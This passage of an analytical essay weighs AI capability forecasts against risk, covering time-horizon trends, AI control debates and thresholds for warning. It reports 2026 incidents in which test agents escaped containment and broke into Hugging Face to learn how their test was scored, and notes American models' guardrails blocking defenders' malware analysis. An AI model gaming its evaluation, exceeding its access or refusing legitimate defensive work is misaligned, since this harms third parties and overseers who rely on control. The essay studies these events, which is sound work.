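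He doesn't base this on what models can't do. In his view, a responsible sceptic accepts that human abilities have no mysterious ingredient that machines must lack, and doesn't confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall. He concedes that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour his opponents. He cites Kinniment and colleagues for time horizons that have doubled every three to four months since 2024. He also cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician had just announced after working with Claude. He says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so society has to plan for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

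One of his general reasons is that crazy things rarely happen, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, he is arguing for a low starting probability. If we begin at 1%, two independent observations that are each five times as likely if the claim is true only bring us to 20%. The argument is sound, but the 1% depends on the choice of reference class. The largest and fastest transformation in history is rare by definition, but it could result from a series of years of growth, each of which would be common for a technology that has already grown for many years.

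Some people think Williams concedes too little on speed. Zvi, writing about METR's investigation of Anthropic and not in reply to Williams, says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in between. Williams cites the investigation himself. It is strong evidence that progress at one company has sped up, but weaker evidence for Zvi's extrapolation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for how long the acceleration will last.

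Others would say that he concedes too much. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and AI's performance on real research tasks is growing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", which will spread slowly because firms and institutions change slowly. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Mounk explains that, in their view, a model may be able to translate any text long before publishers use it. Williams told him that machines more capable than people won't be normal at all, and that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time. His doubts about speed therefore apply only to an extremely fast forecast.

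Agreement about direction is also less useful than it sounds. Simon was right about the direction in 1965, but a company that had planned for 1985 on his advice would have failed. Accepting the direction while doubting the speed is useful only with an estimate of how much slower progress will be. The grading of AI 2027 found that the early part of the scenario was unfolding at 65–90% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario places two years ahead arrives after 27 to 37 months. So far, then, the delay has been about a year at most, even for this very fast forecast. It could be far longer for the later parts, in which AI does most of the research, because nothing has yet tested those.

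### One, five and twenty years ahead

The right mix of evidence depends on how far ahead we look. The table below shows how quickly different kinds of evidence lose their value. In the first row, we assume that half of all temporary shortcomings disappear each year. The next two rows use Lindy's rule, first for an advance as large as the 2017 transformer and then for a trend that began in 2019. The last row compares forecasts of the time horizon based on METR's fastest and slowest doubling times, 89 and 196 days.

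| | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's temporary shortcomings that remain | 50% | 3% | about one in a million |
| Chance of another advance as large as the transformer | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| Chance that the trend ends or changes | 13% | 42% | 74% |
| Highest trend forecast divided by the lowest | 5 | about 2,400 | about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

Over one year, a trend is a fairly good guide to how much models will improve on average, as the 2025 forecasts of test scores suggest, but shortcomings are a better guide to where they will still fail. OpenAI reports that in its own research, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Someone deciding which work to hand over to agents in 2027 needs that breakdown more than the average.

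Large jumps are also easier to rule out over a short period. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will come true, because little time is left for what would have to happen first.

Over five years, a bare list of failures is nearly useless, because hardly any of the temporary ones will remain. A failure still counts if it has a good explanation and has survived serious attempts to fix it. Trends count too, but over that period the forecasts differ enormously depending on the assumed pace. Even so, the slowest of METR's three rates would take Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 320 minutes to about 3,400 hours by November 2030, more than a year and a half of full-time work. People who choose the slowest rate must still expect a very large change, unless they have a reason to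 think the trend will slow further. The best candidates are limits on money, power and data, because people can estimate when they will matter.

Accuracy over one year doesn't show whose five-year forecast is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on the year's questions. They could agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much higher scores must go before machines outdo human workers, or about whether the tests measure the right thing. Forecasters should therefore widen their estimates as they look further ahead. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project thought his group's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The group now also assumes in its forecasts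 that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation or a long pause should make the forecasts later still.

Neither today's failures nor today's growth rates help much in predicting AI twenty years ahead. By Lindy's rule, the field will probably have had another advance as large as the transformer by then, so we could infer little about AI in 2046 from even a proven limit on language models. Extending METR's trend lines that far gives meaningless numbers. Forecasters have to rely on broader considerations, such as the existence of brains, how much societies will spend, and the poor record of earlier twenty-year predictions. Someone who doubted Simon in 1965 because of all the things computers couldn't do would have been right about 1985, but the same list of failures would not have helped them predict 2026.

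## Does more capability mean more risk?

Even if we knew that AI agents would be able to do a month of skilled work on their own by 2028, we wouldn't know how much harm they would cause. The harm also depends on what the agents tend to do, what people give them access to, and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a company, without being asked to, in one task out of a thousand. It has the internet access it needs in one task out of ten, and with that access, one attempt in ten succeeds. One task in 100,000 then ends in a break-in, so if a developer's agents do ten million tasks a month, they cause a hundred break-ins. If the next model is twice as good at breaking in and nothing else changes, the number doubles. If training also makes attempts half as common, the number stays at a hundred.

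People give a more capable agent more tasks and more access because it is more useful, and the agent may also find ways to get access that nobody gave it. Both effects make risk grow faster than capability, though defenders can use better models too.

### When does a shortcoming protect us?

An agent that loses its way in long tasks can't carry out a plan that needs months of careful work. That is a good reason to worry less about elaborate plots by present systems. But unreliability protects us only if failure costs the agent something. Let s be the chance that a single attack succeeds, and c the chance that defenders notice a failed attack and stop the agent for good. If the agent keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before they stop it is

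s / (s + (1 − s)c).

An agent that succeeds in one attack out of a hundred has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts if nobody notices its failures. If defenders notice one failure in ten and stop the agent when they do, its chance of ever succeeding is 9%. Doubling the agent's success rate raises that chance to 17%, but it falls back to 9% if defenders also notice twice the share of failures.

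A weakness also stops protecting us when somebody else can make up for it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that we should expect the first society-wide harm to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. A model with expert knowledge of biology could be dangerous without being able to run a laboratory or plan a year ahead, because a malicious biologist can do both. The article makes an exception for loss of control, which it treats as a danger only from AGI, but the incidents of 2026 make that exception doubtful.

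Shortcomings can even add to the risk if people trust a system more than they should. Suppose a system gets one case in ten wrong, and an employee who knows this checks every case and catches 95% of the mistakes. Five cases in a thousand then go wrong. The next version gets only one case in a hundred wrong, so the employee stops checking, and ten cases in a thousand go wrong, twice as many as before. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* makes the general point that an unreliable AI with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm without any ambitions of its own.

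### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information about how the test was grading them, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. METR's investigators found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Philipp Dubach, a blogger, puts the campaign at about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. The agents stole internal credentials, but Hugging Face saw no sign that they had tampered with its public models or data, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

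At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites a report that the two companies are looking into tens of thousands of further cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. We would need the total number of runs to calculate a rate.

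According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many people who work on AI safety see these events as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, while many security professionals see companies that skipped basic precautions. Both readings are compatible with the facts, because the attack on Hugging Face needed both agents that would break into another company for the sake of a test and a test environment they could get out of.

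People who fear a takeover can fairly infer that today's agents sometimes do serious things nobody authorised, and that developers don't always notice in time. This doesn't show that the agents were after power, and METR thought their main motive was to understand the scoring. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software doesn't need a will of its own to do terrible damage.

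Security professionals can reasonably infer that known methods would have prevented this attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Carelessness contributed to the attack, but that is no reason to expect fewer incidents unless companies become more careful. Capability also mattered, since GPT-3 would have done no damage in the same poorly secured environment.

The attack also shows why a model's shortcomings are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Dubach reports that OpenAI has said GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved. That model fell short at open-ended research in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, but it could still help break into a real company.

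Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it afterwards. It first tried leading American models, but their safety guardrails blocked the analysis of malicious software, so it used a Chinese model instead (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the US government had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. More than 40 organisations then formed an alliance to develop open security tools.

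Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that access to AI should be broad because defenders need good tools to secure their own sites. Attackers get the same tools, however, so the balance depends on who uses them better. Defenders have to protect every target while an attacker needs only one weak one, but defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses before anyone else does. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

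### Newport's reckless experiments

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*. Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* rejects the forecast but not the worry about AI companies.

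Newport, a computer scientist and author, says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. Nobody knows how to, or even whether it is possible. If it is possible, he thinks it would take many more technical breakthroughs. He dismisses the idea that models will make those breakthroughs themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. But he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

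He blames the attack on Hugging Face on this attitude. Millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, but OpenAI removed restrictions, added dangerous features and ran a large number of agents with poor containment, to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. If the companies carry on like this, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He thinks they could avoid even that by concentrating on useful products and ordinary safety practice, but he no longer expects them to and now wants outside intervention.

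Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 can accept everything he says about recklessness, and has more reason to be alarmed by it. But his claim that the harm will stop at mayhem depends on his forecast that progress will fall well short of superintelligence. If the companies stay as careless as he expects and their agents become much more capable, the same kind of experiment could do far more damage. The evidence for his forecast is much weaker than the evidence for carelessness.

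### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason to doubt that rising capability will bring catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to give a machine.

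They also think institutions are slow to hand over important decisions. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is caution. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts.

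AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious ones. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institution. The project's scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models.

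In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access isn't the same as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. Surveys of doctors' AI use include harmless uses such as transcribing notes. In one survey, only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

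Both sides may be describing their evidence correctly, because the economic benefit of AI depends on what the average firm does with it, while the risk of catastrophe depends more on the least careful organisation that has a dangerous system. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The 2026 incidents are a problem for one part of the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so we needn't worry as much about the speed of development. But Hugging Face was the victim of a test. They could reply that letting an agent reach the internet is already a kind of deployment. In that case, though, the usual chances to step in, such as a customer's decision not to buy, come too late.

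They have become more cautious about control, meaning safeguards that work even if the AI itself can't be trusted. In the guide they wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". After the incidents they wrote that controlling agents isn't a solved problem, and called for more research, usable tools, and legal liability for what a company's agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable early on but expects it to fail against systems much cleverer than the people guarding them. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which can't rely on computer security alone because it also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

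The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no present system should have autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They also agree that AI able to do virtually everything the best people can would not be a normal technology if it came within ten years.

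None of these views implies that an AI will very probably be able to book a flight to Paris reliably by the end of 2029, so a failure to do so would do little to show which view is right.

### Grace's gaps in the case for catastrophe

A very powerful AI would be a catastrophe only if it used its power badly. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarises the usual argument that it would. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for us, and systems with terrible goals will probably be able to take control of the future. Grace looks for gaps in all three steps. Even if each step is probable, the conclusion may not be. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 34%.

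Grace points out that a system can work towards a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast as a good manager does, and never consider reshaping the world for Walmart's benefit. Its values might also be close enough to ours. People often say that human values are fragile because leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, could spoil everything. Grace answers that programs that learn to produce faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, even though a face without one looks badly wrong.

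She also doubts that intelligence brings overwhelming power. People owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation, and a genius in the Stone Age would have struggled to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Finally, the argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, but we don't expect them to end the world.

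As Grace's picture would suggest, OpenAI's agents pursued a narrow, short-term goal and showed no sign of trying to rule anyone, but they still attacked a company. The comparison with faces is weaker for agents, because anyone can see a missing nose, while a model may behave well in every situation its developers have tried and badly in a new one.

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, so their power may be better compared with that of an organisation than that of one genius. Grace allows for this, and guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Corporations also consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime. She concluded that catastrophe is a reasonable concern, but didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

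### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave governments unprepared when the harm comes.

AI Futures Project compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people. One saw exponential growth in cases and expected a disaster. The other thought that very bad scenarios seldom happen, even if it couldn't say why this one wouldn't. AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty. One pandemic doesn't show that people who extrapolate are usually right, and AI Futures Project itself mentions the unfounded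 panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but warnings can be worth acting on even if most of them turn out to be wrong.

A precaution that costs $1 and would halve a $100 loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations for AI because the probabilities are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war also vary widely, up to tenfold between two groups of skilled forecasters, and nobody concludes that we should ignore the danger.

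The objection matters most for expensive measures. If one person puts the chance of the loss at 0.1% and another at 10%, they will disagree about the precaution above. But both should accept an equally effective precaution that costs 0.01 units, since even the sceptic expects it to save 0.05 units. The joint statement supports several fairly cheap measures, such as independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

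False alarms also do harm, however. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating it in a few companies. Hugging Face's trouble with American models is a small example of a precaution that hindered the defenders. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. ITWeb treats the fear of a computer apocalypse in 2000 as a scare, but notes that the fault was real and took a lot of work to fix.

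### How much warning would a threshold give?

One way to limit false alarms is to act only once models reach a measured level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their tests for agents into an early warning system of this kind. This approach works only if the warning comes early enough.

Suppose a task that takes a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work, becomes dangerous when an AI can do it without help. A government sets its threshold at one eighth of that, a time horizon of 20 hours. Going from 20 to 160 hours takes three doublings. The government has a year to respond if horizons double every four months, or about nine months if they double every 89 days.

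Some responses take longer than that. Replacing old software in hospitals and power stations, or negotiating a treaty, could easily take two years. To get two years' warning, the government has to set the threshold lower:

| Doubling time | Warning from a threshold at one eighth | Threshold needed for two years' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 months | 33 minutes |
| 4 months | 12 months | 2.5 hours |
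| 196 days | 19 months | 12 hours |

Models had reached all three horizons in the last column by February 2026. They would therefore already have reached the warning threshold for slow measures against this danger, even at the slowest of these rates.

The actual warning time could be even shorter. METR's main set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the government might have noticed only some time after a model crossed the 20-hour threshold. A model can also occasionally succeed at tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did in METR's data, a model that completes 20-hour tasks half the time would complete 160-hour tasks about 16% of the time. In five independent attempts, it would have a 58% chance of at least one success. If failed attempts do little harm to an attacker, the model is already dangerous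 when the warning comes. If a single failure would expose the attacker, the model may need to be much more reliable than 50%, which adds months to the warning time.

Acting on a forecast avoids the delay. AI Futures Project did so in July 2026 when it proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence doesn't arrive before 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But forecasts change, as Daniel Kokotajlo's did, and a law written around one of his dates would soon have looked wrong. A threshold doesn't change with the forecasts, and people who disagree about when a model will cross it can still agree on what should happen then.

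It therefore makes sense to use forecasts to decide which slow preparations to begin now, and thresholds to trigger quick but costly measures, such as halting a training run. For thresholds to work, someone outside the company has to know when a model crosses one. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the public could lose months of warning. Both camps in the joint statement say that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous, and want companies to publish capability trends and safety incidents quickly.
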